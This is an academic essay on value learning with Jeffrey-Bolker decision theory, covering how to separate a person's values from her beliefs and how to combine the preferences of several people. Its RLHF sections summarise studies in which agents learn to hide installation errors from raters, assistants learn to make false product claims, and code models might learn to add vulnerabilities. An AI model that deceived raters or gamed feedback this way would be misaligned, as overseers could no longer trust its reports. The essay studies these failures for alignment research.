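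Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that the lack of probabilities for acts is a defect in Savage's theory, though it might seem to be an advantage here. Savage's states leave open what the agent will do, so his theory has no probability for any proposition that depends on the agent's choices, even "I will eat dinner tomorrow". Such probabilities may exist even if they play no role in choosing. Desirabilities for states play no role in Savage's theory either, but people plainly have preferences about things they can't control.

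Elliott's other argument is that Spohn and Levi's view requires changes in confidence that the standard rule for learning from evidence can't produce. He is confident today that he will choose a caffeinated drink tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. On their view, his confidence would vanish while he was choosing and then reappear. Elliott allows that people may be unable to consult these beliefs while deliberating, or may have reason to ignore them, but this is a much weaker claim than Spohn and Levi's.

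In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce replies that the betting argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. A bet on your own act gives you a new reason to perform it, so whether you take the bet doesn't show how likely you thought the act was before. Joyce agrees with Spohn that nobody should do something because she is likely to do it, but thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions help explain how those decisions lead to action. Because these beliefs tend to make themselves true, a deliberating agent is free to set aside earlier evidence about what she will do.

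In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of this dispute is about words. What Joyce calls a belief about one's decision, others call an intention, and both sides agree that it doesn't depend on evidence in the usual way. They also imagine a man whose digital assistant estimates the probabilities of his acts from his past behavior. A model could use his own probabilities where he has them and the assistant's where he doesn't.

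A value learner could fill the same gap for the manager. Levi doesn't object to probabilities for acts that a person isn't currently deliberating about, and he complains that Jeffrey's theory fails as a "logic of decision". His objection therefore does little to undermine desirability as Broome understands it. It also doesn't settle what the twin should do. Levi would keep theories that evaluate an act by the probabilities of its consequences given the act, and he notes that these assign acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory.

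### From the manager's valuation to an act

Learning the manager's desirabilities is enough to predict which news she would welcome, but not to decide what to do for her. London and Mohseni make explicit that someone must also specify which propositions count as acts, because she can't choose whatever news she would most like to hear. The learner then needs a rule for choosing among the acts. The evidential and causal rules agree whenever an act is evidence only about things it influences, but can disagree otherwise.

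The choice of rule also affects how much the learner has to know about her probabilities. In the example with four equally likely cases, shipping and waiting both had desirability 0. They stay tied for every value of c, the number that her ranking of propositions leaves open, so the evidential rule always ranks them equally. The causal rule doesn't always rank them equally, because deciding to ship doesn't put a bug into the release, and so the rule gives a bug the same probability for both acts.

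| c | Probability of a bug | Causal value of shipping | Causal value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | 0.6875 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.3125 | −0.33 | 0.13 |

When c is 1/4, shipping is evidence against a bug. This counts in favor of shipping under the evidential rule, but not under the causal rule, which favors waiting. A learner that uses her beliefs and the evidential rule therefore doesn't need to determine c, but one that uses the causal rule must measure her probabilities separately just to choose as she would.

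The same ambiguity arises when a learner infers values from choices. Elliott points out that Jeffrey's preferences are about what a person finds desirable, whereas Savage's are about what she would choose. If the manager acts nasty toward her twin, a learner that assumes she follows the evidential rule will conclude that acting nasty is the better news for her. That conclusion may be wrong, because she could be following the causal rule and still hoping to find out that she is the sort of person who acts nice.

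## Learning desirabilities from people

A learner can ask the manager how much she would welcome various pieces of news, so it doesn't have to guess which decision rule she follows. Her answers may mislead the learner even if they are honest and coherent, because desirabilities depend on her beliefs as well as her values, as the release example showed.

Broome makes this point with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp, so the value of the swim to her depends on how likely she thinks that is. If she gets cramp, she might drown, so the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely she thinks drowning is, and so on.

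Suppose staying on the beach is worth 0 to her, a swim without cramp 10, a cramp that she survives −20, and drowning −10,000. She expects to get cramp on one swim in 20, and thinks that one cramp in 1,000 is fatal. Then

V(swim with cramp) = 0.999 × (−20) + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −30

V(swim) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8

Now suppose there is a strong current that she doesn't know about, and one cramp in 20 is fatal. If she values the outcomes as before, a swim with cramp is worth −519 and a swim about −16. A learner that copied her figure of 8 for the swim would recommend it, although by her own values she should stay on the beach. Even the −10,000 may depend on a belief, for instance about what would happen to her children without her.

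### Separating values from beliefs

An obvious remedy is to learn her beliefs too and replace them with better ones. *Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, shows that a full set of desirabilities already contains the beliefs. If T is the certain proposition, and A and not-A differ in desirability, Jeffrey's formula gives

P(A) = [V(T) − V(not-A)] / [V(A) − V(not-A)]

In the release example, a serious bug had desirability −1.5 and its absence 1.5, so the probability of a bug is (0 − 1.5) / (−1.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. But a ranking doesn't determine the numerical desirabilities used in this calculation. The learner therefore needs ratings that reflect how strongly she feels, or separate evidence about what she believes.

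The learner must also decide which of her values to keep when it changes her probabilities. If it corrects only the swimmer's estimate of her chance of getting cramp and keeps her −30 for a swim with cramp, it keeps her mistake about the current, which affects that value. To remove the mistake, the learner has to find propositions whose value to her doesn't depend on such beliefs.

*Utility* calls these the person's "concerns" and describes them as propositions with uniform utility, meaning that she doesn't care how they come true. Someone whose only basic desires are to be free from pain and to be rich has four concerns, one for each combination of the two. Being free from pain is not a concern by itself, because its value to her depends on how likely she thinks she is to be rich as well. In another of the chapter's examples, you want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it when you hear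 that Bob is coming, and want it again when you hear about the free beer. Your basic desires may have stayed the same, but a learner that tracked only the invitation's desirability would record two changes of mind.

Broome holds that Bolker's theory has no propositions whose value is independent of beliefs, since every proposition divides into further cases. This seems too strong, because the cases may all be equally good. If the swimmer doesn't care how a coin lands, coin tosses can divide her swim into ever more cases, none better or worse than the others. A complete ranking would show which propositions are concerns, because all the cases of a concern would tie, but it wouldn't show how far apart the concerns are in value.

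Broome's worry remains in practice, because no finite list of questions can establish that nothing else about a swim matters to the swimmer. A learner can only divide a proposition in the ways that seem most likely to matter, and stop when the swimmer finds the resulting cases about equally good.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have met the same problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who judge a system's work without seeing all of it. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has a degree of belief B(h given o) in each history h that might lie behind it. If G(h) is what a history is worth to her, she values the observation at

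sum over h of B(h given o) × G(h)

The rater then compares observations under the Bradley–Terry model, with these values as scores. The sum is Jeffrey's average, weighted by her beliefs, for the proposition "something happened that produced this log".

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. It can skip a difficult package, try to install it with a command that leaves any errors in the log, or try a command that hides them. A successful installation appears in the log with either command. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the agent has either skipped it or hidden a failure. Suppose success is worth 4 to the rater, skipping 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −5, and half of all attempts succeed. When the package doesn't appear in the log, a trusting rater thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a hidden failure and a suspicious rater thinks there is a 0.8 chance,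 so that log is worth −1 to the trusting rater and −4 to the suspicious one.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the trusting rater | Average value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Tries, shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, hides errors | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Standard training favors whatever looks best, so the trusting rater's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. A suspicious rater can cause a different fault, which they call overjustification. For example, an agent may fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read, because she would otherwise assume it had done nothing. They prove that if a given history always produces the same observation, and training and the rater's real values favor different policies, then the policy that training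 favors has at least one of these faults.

Even a learner that knows exactly what the rater believes may not be able to recover the rater's values. From the trusting rater's choices between logs, it can infer only that 0.8 times the value of skipping plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure equals −1. The true values, 0 and −5, satisfy this equation, but so do −2.25 and 4, which make a hidden failure as good as a success. More comparisons of the same logs can't rule out the second pair. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't rule out a change to G if its average under the rater's beliefs is the same for every observation and some reward function could produce it.

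In some settings, the only such change is adding a constant to G, and a learner that knows the rater's beliefs can recover her values. Small errors about her beliefs then cause only small errors about her values. Lang and colleagues also simulated four cases in which standard training failed. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attribute one success to luck.

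The learner here knows the person's beliefs, unlike in Bolker's theorem, where it knows how she ranks everything but not what she believes. The ambiguity arises because she never judges a hidden failure separately from a skipped package. Asking her directly about "the agent hid a failed installation" would resolve it, and she could answer without ever having seen such a case. This is a practical advantage of asking about propositions instead of showing people samples of behavior.

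### Features, goals and continuations

Nobody has a degree of belief in every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore replaces histories with features, the higher-level properties that a rater cares about. A piece of work has each feature to some degree, and the rater may be wrong about that degree. Her score is a weighted sum of the degrees to which she believes the work has the features.

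In Lang and Forré's example, the features of a piece of code are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. Suppose the rater misses a vulnerability in some valid code and gives the code a 3, her weight for validity. If she notices no vulnerability in any other sample, her scores fit any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add vulnerabilities. They show that one more sample can fix this. If she notices the vulnerability in another piece of valid code and gives that code a −2, her weight for vulnerabilities must be −5. Given what she missed in the first sample, a learner can then correct her 3 to −2.

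In general, a learner can recover a person's values if the features of every possible piece of work are a weighted sum of the features she believes she sees in the samples. The learner must know both the true features and her beliefs about them. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the learner use a different set of features, as long as a linear map turns them into hers and also matches her beliefs. They propose building such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

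Adding up weights also restricts which values a learner can represent. The software manager wants a release to ship this week only if it has no serious bug, so no single weight for "ships this week" fits her values. A learner could add "ships with a serious bug" as another feature, but it would first have to identify that combination as relevant. The concerns in *Utility* avoid this problem because each one is a whole combination, but there are far more concerns than features.

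Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate goals from beliefs in another way. They consider people who compare short clips of an agent's behavior. Someone watching a chess game may prefer the clip in which a player captures the queen, although all she wants is for that player to win. A learner that ignores her expectations might conclude that she values capturing queens. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

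rewards during the clip + value of the state at the end

The second term represents how she expects things to continue, and she may be wrong. Two clips that end in the same state have the same second term, so any difference between their scores comes from the rewards, which represent her goals.

They prove that under two assumptions, any rewards and end values that fit all her comparisons of clips give the right rewards for ranking complete futures, even if her expectations are wrong. The first is that some reward function expresses how she ranks complete futures. The second is that she imagines every clip continuing according to the same rules, under which the starting point makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. This succeeds in removing beliefs from values, but it requires a ready-made list of states and actions for the rewards to attach to. If "the agent tells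 the customer that the backup worked" counts as one action, its reward still depends on how likely the rater thinks it is that the backup worked.

The learner's beliefs can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a learner that must estimate hidden states from an imperfect model. Errors in those estimates make the inferred rewards less accurate, in addition to the usual error from limited data.

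### Correcting the forecast before asking

There is evidence that raters' expectations affect their judgments. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that watched nothing.

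Dandekar and colleagues would keep such beliefs. They think raters should judge a risky maneuver by what the trained car will be able to do, since praising a fast route along a cliff is dangerous if the car can't follow it reliably. In a simulated grid with cliffs, they trained an agent that acted at random half the time. It scored −7.36 on average when the simulated rater knew about the randomness and −8.45 when the rater assumed perfect control. There were exceptions to this pattern. With only 10% randomness, the rater who assumed perfect control got the better result.

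A system can also influence the forecasts people use to judge it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model simulating customers. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had bought something and found out how it turned out. Two hundred people then tried the assistants. Each person shopped for a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase had that feature.

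| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims about products, because its training counted customers' hopes as much as their satisfaction.

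In Jeffrey's terms, Liang and colleagues replace a question about "the customer buys this television" with one about "the customer buys this television and it lacks 8K resolution". The desirability of the more specific proposition depends less on her forecast, so the learner doesn't have to infer that forecast. The outcomes shown in training can come from the AI's own model of the world. That model may be wrong, but the AI can't improve its ratings by persuading the customer to make a more optimistic forecast. The method works best when one fact settles whether a purchase was good. Showing someone the outcome of a career change would take much longer, and she would still be guessing about the rest of her life.

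### What the frequency of a choice measures

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better option more often when its advantage is larger. If they do, choice frequencies show how strong a preference is, which a ranking does not. On the manager's original numbers, a clean release this week beats a clean late release by 1, and a late release with a bug beats a shipped bug by 1, so she should make the better choice about 73% of the time in both comparisons. The second set of numbers from the release example fits her ranking equally well, but the gaps are 0.53 and 2.67, so the frequencies should be about 63% and 94%. Watching her choose repeatedly could therefore reveal her probabilities as well as her values.

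*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this. In its model, the log odds of choosing one option over another are η + β × Δ, where Δ is the real difference in value, β is the person's level of attention, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for the option on the left. An even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Under the standard model, an even split always implies that they are about equally good. A manager who chooses correctly 94% of the time when a shipped bug is involved may see a large difference in value, or may just be more attentive because bugs alarm her.

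Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose correctly in every pair, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. In Xing's example, the log odds of a correct choice are five times as large for B and C as for the other two pairs. If the log odds are small and all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A. More data of the same kind won't help, because with suitable defaults any set of values fits the choice frequencies.

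Xing found signs that a single score per model doesn't fully fit votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Single scores can't produce that excess, but it was small, and pooling different people and prompts could have caused it.

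Response times may help. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One could infer something about the size of the difference from the response time, but almost nothing from a single choice. But judging angles is much simpler than judging a release, and someone may also answer quickly because she has missed the point.

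### Do people's judgments fit the theory?

All these methods assume that people's judgments have roughly the structure of Jeffrey's theory, apart from noise. Partition invariance, for example, requires the probabilities of the cases to add up to the probability of the whole. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely a death in the United States was to have each of several causes. On average, the students put natural causes at 58%. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who assign probabilities to a list of cases lean toward giving each an equal share, so their answers depend on how the list divides the possibilities.

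The way a question divides up an event could easily change what a learner recommends. Suppose the manager values a release at 5 if nothing goes wrong and −10 if something does. When asked about trouble in general, she gives it a probability of 0.3, so the release is worth 0.5. When asked separately about crashes, lost data and other trouble, she gives probabilities that add up to 0.4, so the release is worth −1. A learner should divide the event in several ways and treat the spread of answers as a measure of its uncertainty. It should be especially careful if it uses her stated probabilities to settle what her ranking leaves open.

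People also appear to violate averaging, which requires the value of a lottery to lie between the values of its prizes. Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu reported in 2006 that people would pay about $26 for a $50 gift certificate, but only about $16 for a lottery with equal chances of a $50 or a $100 certificate, so they priced the lottery below its worse prize.

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Ortmann, Prokosheva and colleagues (2007), in *Valuing a Risky Prospect Less than Its Worst Outcome*, reported that they could undo the result and suggested that the task had been ambiguous. *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008) found the effect again even when people pricing the $50 certificate knew about the $100 one. This counts against the idea that the better prize makes the worse one look poor. The paper also considers whether people misunderstood the instructions or dislike uncertainty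 itself. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, replicated the main finding in two larger, more representative surveys, with three qualifications, one of which concerns telling people explicitly that they will get at least the worse option.

The effect is probably real for some wordings, but it doesn't clearly violate averaging. Someone who dislikes uncertainty may value "she wins a $50 certificate in a lottery" less than "she gets a $50 certificate outright". The lottery can then be worth less than an outright certificate while its value still lies between the values of its own two cases. If people misunderstood the offer, they were pricing a different proposition. The original study also compared different groups of people, so it doesn't show that any one person ranked a proposition below both of its cases.

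The drawback of this defense of averaging is that a learner that can always describe the cases more finely will never find a violation. *Utility* similarly argues that no pattern of behavior can by itself refute expected utility, because the person might have a basic desire to behave in just that way. A learner that uses averaging as a check must therefore decide in advance which differences between cases it will accept as reasons.

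### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Demski's claim that people compare events more naturally than they score worlds is convincing but limited. Everyone in these experiments judged something that left most of the world open, and no experimenter could have presented a complete world. But people can find a question easy and still answer it inconsistently, as the students did with causes of death. Someone's everyday desirabilities also depend on her beliefs, so a learner designed to correct those beliefs must find underlying values that don't. These values attach to propositions about everything she ultimately cares about, and such propositions closely resemble Savage's consequences. Jeffrey's theory lets the learner approach them gradually and use coarse answers on the way, but the learner still needs them.

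Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to both frameworks. They argue that preferences represent values poorly, because they leave out the rich meaning of ideas such as honesty or kindness, and because some values can't be measured against each other. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant. The people the system affects would negotiate these standards.

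Suppose two managers both want to tell customers about a bug, one because she values honesty and the other because she fears being caught. They may rank "we tell the customers" equally high, but they will rank "we say nothing and nobody ever finds out" differently. A learner that asks about preferences over enough propositions can discover some of the reasons behind them. But it can't make incomparable values comparable, and Bolker's completeness axiom requires the managers to rank them anyway.

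The learner also can't tell which desires a person ought to act on. *Utility* gives the example of someone in an abusive relationship who has been manipulated so that her strongest desire is to please her partner. Utility in the chapter's sense measures whatever motivates her, so a learner could identify that desire correctly, remove the influence of every false belief, and still help her do things that hurt her. It could ask whether she would want to keep the desire, but the manipulation may have shaped that answer too. Someone has to judge which of her preferences deserve weight, and on this point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that a theory of coherent preference is not enough, whatever the preferences are about.

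## Combining the preferences of several people

An AI system that serves a company or a country has to answer to many people, who disagree about what is likely and what is good. Suppose a value learner has found each person's ranking of propositions. It could then look for a coherent ranking for the whole group that respects unanimity, meaning that the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in it does. But when people's beliefs differ, there is often no such ranking.

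### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about lotteries with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions. First, each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys expected utility theory. Second, the group's ranking does too. Third, if everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group, and the group strictly prefers it if at least one person does. Then we can choose a utility function for each person such that the group ranks lotteries by the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

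To see why it has to be a sum, suppose X is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, Y is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and Z is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss between X and Y is also worth 0.5 to each, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and Z, and the group must be too. But a group that cares only about its worst-off member values X and Y at 0, and therefore the coin toss at 0, while it values Z at 0.5. By the theorem, every rule other than a weighted sum leads to some conflict of this kind. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare Ann's units with Bob's, and critics of Harsanyi deny that utilities of this sort measure well-being at all. Greaves defends him on that point.

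Harsanyi also assumes that each person can compare any two lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a 2026 paper, drops this assumption and studies people who each have several utility functions and leave some pairs of lotteries unranked.

The argument about the coin works because Ann and Bob agree on its chances. Now suppose that proposition A is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and proposition B is worth 10 to Bob and nothing to Ann. Given that one of the two is true, Ann thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it is A, and Bob thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it is B.

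| | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A or B | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Ann's and Bob's rankings both satisfy the averaging axiom, but their sum does not. A and B tie at 10, so "A or B" should also be worth 10. Unequal weights prevent the violation only if one person counts more than nine times as much as the other.

The conflict is worse in Savage's framework. As Mongin summarizes in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), if people's beliefs and values differ enough, a group that obeys Savage's axioms and respects unanimous strict preferences must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the group must also respect unanimous indifference, no group ranking meets all these conditions.

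### Broome's results

Broome asked whether Harsanyi's theorem holds in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which doesn't require anyone to rank artificial gambles. He assumed that each person and the group coherently rank the same complete, atomless algebra of propositions, and that the group respects unanimity. A proposition is neutral for someone if it has desirability 0 for them, as the certain proposition does. Broome also assumed a minimal independence between people, meaning that for each person, some proposition is neutral for everyone else but not for her.

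From these assumptions he proved that the group's weighted value, Q, is a sum of the individuals' weighted values, each multiplied by a positive number:

Q(group) = e₁Q₁ + e₂Q₂ + … + eₙQₙ

Broome's proof starts with a proposition A that is good for Ann and bad for Bob. He joins A to something bad for Ann alone and something good for Bob alone, in amounts that make the whole neutral for both. By unanimity, the whole is also neutral for the group, so the group's Q for A must cancel its Q for the two compensating pieces. The amounts needed depend only on Ann's Q and Bob's Q for A.

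This is only half of Harsanyi's conclusion, because desirability is Q divided by P. If everyone divides by the same P, the group's desirabilities are sums of the individuals' desirabilities. Broome proved that the desirabilities add in this way whenever changing P and V can make all the probabilities, including the group's, agree without altering any ranking. He stated the converse without proving it.

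Unanimity requires some agreement about probabilities, but only for propositions that are neutral for everyone. Suppose A and B are two such propositions, and the group thinks them equally probable while Ann thinks A more probable. Suppose also that a proposition G is good for Ann and neutral for Bob. Ann prefers "G or B" to "G or A" because it makes G more likely by her probabilities. Bob is indifferent between the two, so the group should prefer "G or B" as well. But by the group's own probabilities, they are equally good.

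Broome needed two strong assumptions to force agreement on everything else. One is that everyone's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. The other is that for every person and every proposition, there is another proposition that the person finds equally good or bad and that is neutral for everyone else. Broome finds the second assumption implausible. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war close to the bottom, so for each of these people there would have to be something else just as bad that is neutral for everyone else.

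With both assumptions, a coherent group that respects unanimity must rank propositions by a sum of its members' desirabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But such a group can exist only if its members agree about every probability. Real people don't, so for them the theorem mostly shows that no such ranking exists.

### A group with beliefs that nobody holds

Broome's first counterexample shows what can happen without unlimited desirabilities. Propositions are regions of a line segment of length one. Two people, again called Ann and Bob, both take a region's probability to be its length, and their desirabilities are constant within each quarter of the segment.

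| Quarter | P for both people | V for Ann | V for Bob | P for the group | Q for the group | V for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Second | 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The group's Q is the average of Ann's and Bob's. Its P is their shared probability plus a quarter of the difference between Ann's Q and Bob's. This P makes the fourth quarter three times as probable as the second, although Ann and Bob both consider them equally probable.

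The group still respects unanimity. If a proposition is worth u to Ann and v to Bob, its desirability for the group is

2(u + v) / (4 + u − v)

Since u and v always lie between −1 and 1, this increases whenever either of them does, but it is not a sum. The right half of the segment is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and the group values it at 0.4. The middle half is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the group values it at 0.67. Unequal weights can't explain this, because the left half, worth −1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, would then get −0.4, and it gets −0.67. Broome proved that no permitted change of anyone's scale turns the group's desirabilities into a sum.

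This case can easily be repaired if the group adopts the probabilities that Ann and Bob share and keeps its Q. Its desirabilities then become a simple average of theirs. Broome's other counterexample has no such repair. The two people in it have unlimited desirabilities and different beliefs. One gives the left half of the segment a probability of 0.375, and the other gives it 0.625. A group that averages their P's and their Q's respects unanimity, but no group ranking can be a sum of their desirabilities.

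Broome expected a wider choice of scales to make it easier to find a sum, and was surprised to find the opposite. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem succeeds in other theories partly because they require the group to respect unanimity about gambles that could never exist. This fits a remark in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) that Mongin's impossibility result persists even when the value of an outcome may depend on the state, provided that preferences identify a unique belief. In Bolker's theory, preferences usually fit more than one belief.

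### Averaging the arrows

Demski has suggested that the method in Broome's other counterexample works in general, though he said he hadn't worked it out in detail. Each person's preferences give every proposition an arrow, with P to the right and Q upward. The group's arrow for a proposition would be the average of everyone's arrows for it. The result is always coherent, because averaging probability measures gives a probability measure and averaging signed measures gives a signed measure. But an example with three incompatible propositions shows that it can violate unanimity.

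| | P for Ann | V for Ann | P for Bob | V for Bob | Average P | Average Q | Pooled V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 9 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |
| C | 0.9 | −1.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.5 |

Ann and Bob both prefer A to B, but the pooled ranking puts B far above A. The pooled value of a proposition is the average of their two values, weighted by how probable each of them thinks the proposition is. Ann values A at 10 and Bob values it at 0, but Bob thinks A is nine times as probable as Ann does, so his value counts nine times as much as hers. For B, Ann's value counts nine times as much as Bob's.

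Averaging also depends on numbers that the rankings don't determine. Suppose we change Ann's P and V with c = 0.8 and Bob's with c = −72.8. Neither person's ranking changes, and both now give A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.738 and 0.172. The pooled value of A becomes 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.56 and B's becomes 0.40 / 0.738 = 0.54, so the group now prefers A. A learner that knew only the two rankings could therefore get either answer.

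Sometimes no choice of c makes Ann and Bob agree. Suppose A divides into two equally desirable cases, and Ann thinks the first is twice as probable as the second, while Bob thinks the reverse. Changing c preserves both ratios, so Ann and Bob will disagree about the relative probabilities of these cases on every scale.

The averages respect unanimity between two options if each person thinks they are equally probable, because the weights are then the same for both. Demski's suggestion is therefore much better suited to choosing a policy for a machine than to ranking propositions in general.

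### Weights that shift with the evidence

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers people with different beliefs who must agree on a policy for a machine they will share. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

His example is a robot that will divide a cake between two people, Ann and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Ann is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the color.

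Critch proved that a Pareto optimal machine must evaluate each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose Ann and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Ann gave a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red, while Bob gave 0.1. If the machine observes that the cake is red, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

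| After the robot sees a red cake | Score with shifted weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets all of it | 13.5 | 15 |
| They split it | 10 | 20 |
| Bob gets all of it | 1.5 | 15 |

A robot with equal weights always splits the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that no other fixed weights would give both people their 27 either. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights would stay the same and the robot would follow Harsanyi's formula.

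Averaging the arrows produces the shifted weights. For every option the robot has after a red cake, Ann's arrow is nine times as long horizontally as Bob's. Because the weights are the same for every option, averaging cannot reverse a preference that Ann and Bob share.

Critch points out that Pareto optimality is a weak standard, because a machine that ignored Bob completely would meet it. The theorem also assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob may have seen something that Ann hasn't, she would do better to find out what he knows than to bet against him. And if the machine has to ask them what they believe, each may have a reason to lie.

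A more basic worry is that people who predict badly lose influence over everything. This is tolerable when they are dividing a cake, but suppose a country shares a powerful AI system with its neighbors and turns out to have been wrong about economic growth. The system would then give less weight to the welfare of that country's children, even though their welfare has nothing to do with growth forecasts. Critch and Russell add that such a contract works only if the parties still honor it after their bets have been settled, and a country that had lost most of its influence would have a strong reason to break it.

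### Agreement for opposite reasons

One can deny that the robot's bet is a good policy even though Ann and Bob both want it. Let p be the true chance of a red cake. The bet is then worth 30p to Ann and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These values add up to 30, so they cannot both reach the 20 that each person would get from splitting the cake, and at least one of them would be better off splitting it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who can fight a duel to the death or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. The duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. Yet whoever wins, their values add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call it off.

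Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich neighbor at no cost. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that a shared preference should persuade an observer only through the reasons behind it, and here the reasons conflict. In Savage's framework, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

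Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore ask the group to respect unanimous indifference only between acts whose results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted sum of their utilities. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) instead count a unanimous preference only if everyone could still hold it under some shared belief. The duel and the bet on the cake both fail this test. In the duel, each man would have to think his own chance of winning greater than 5/6, which is impossible if they share a belief.

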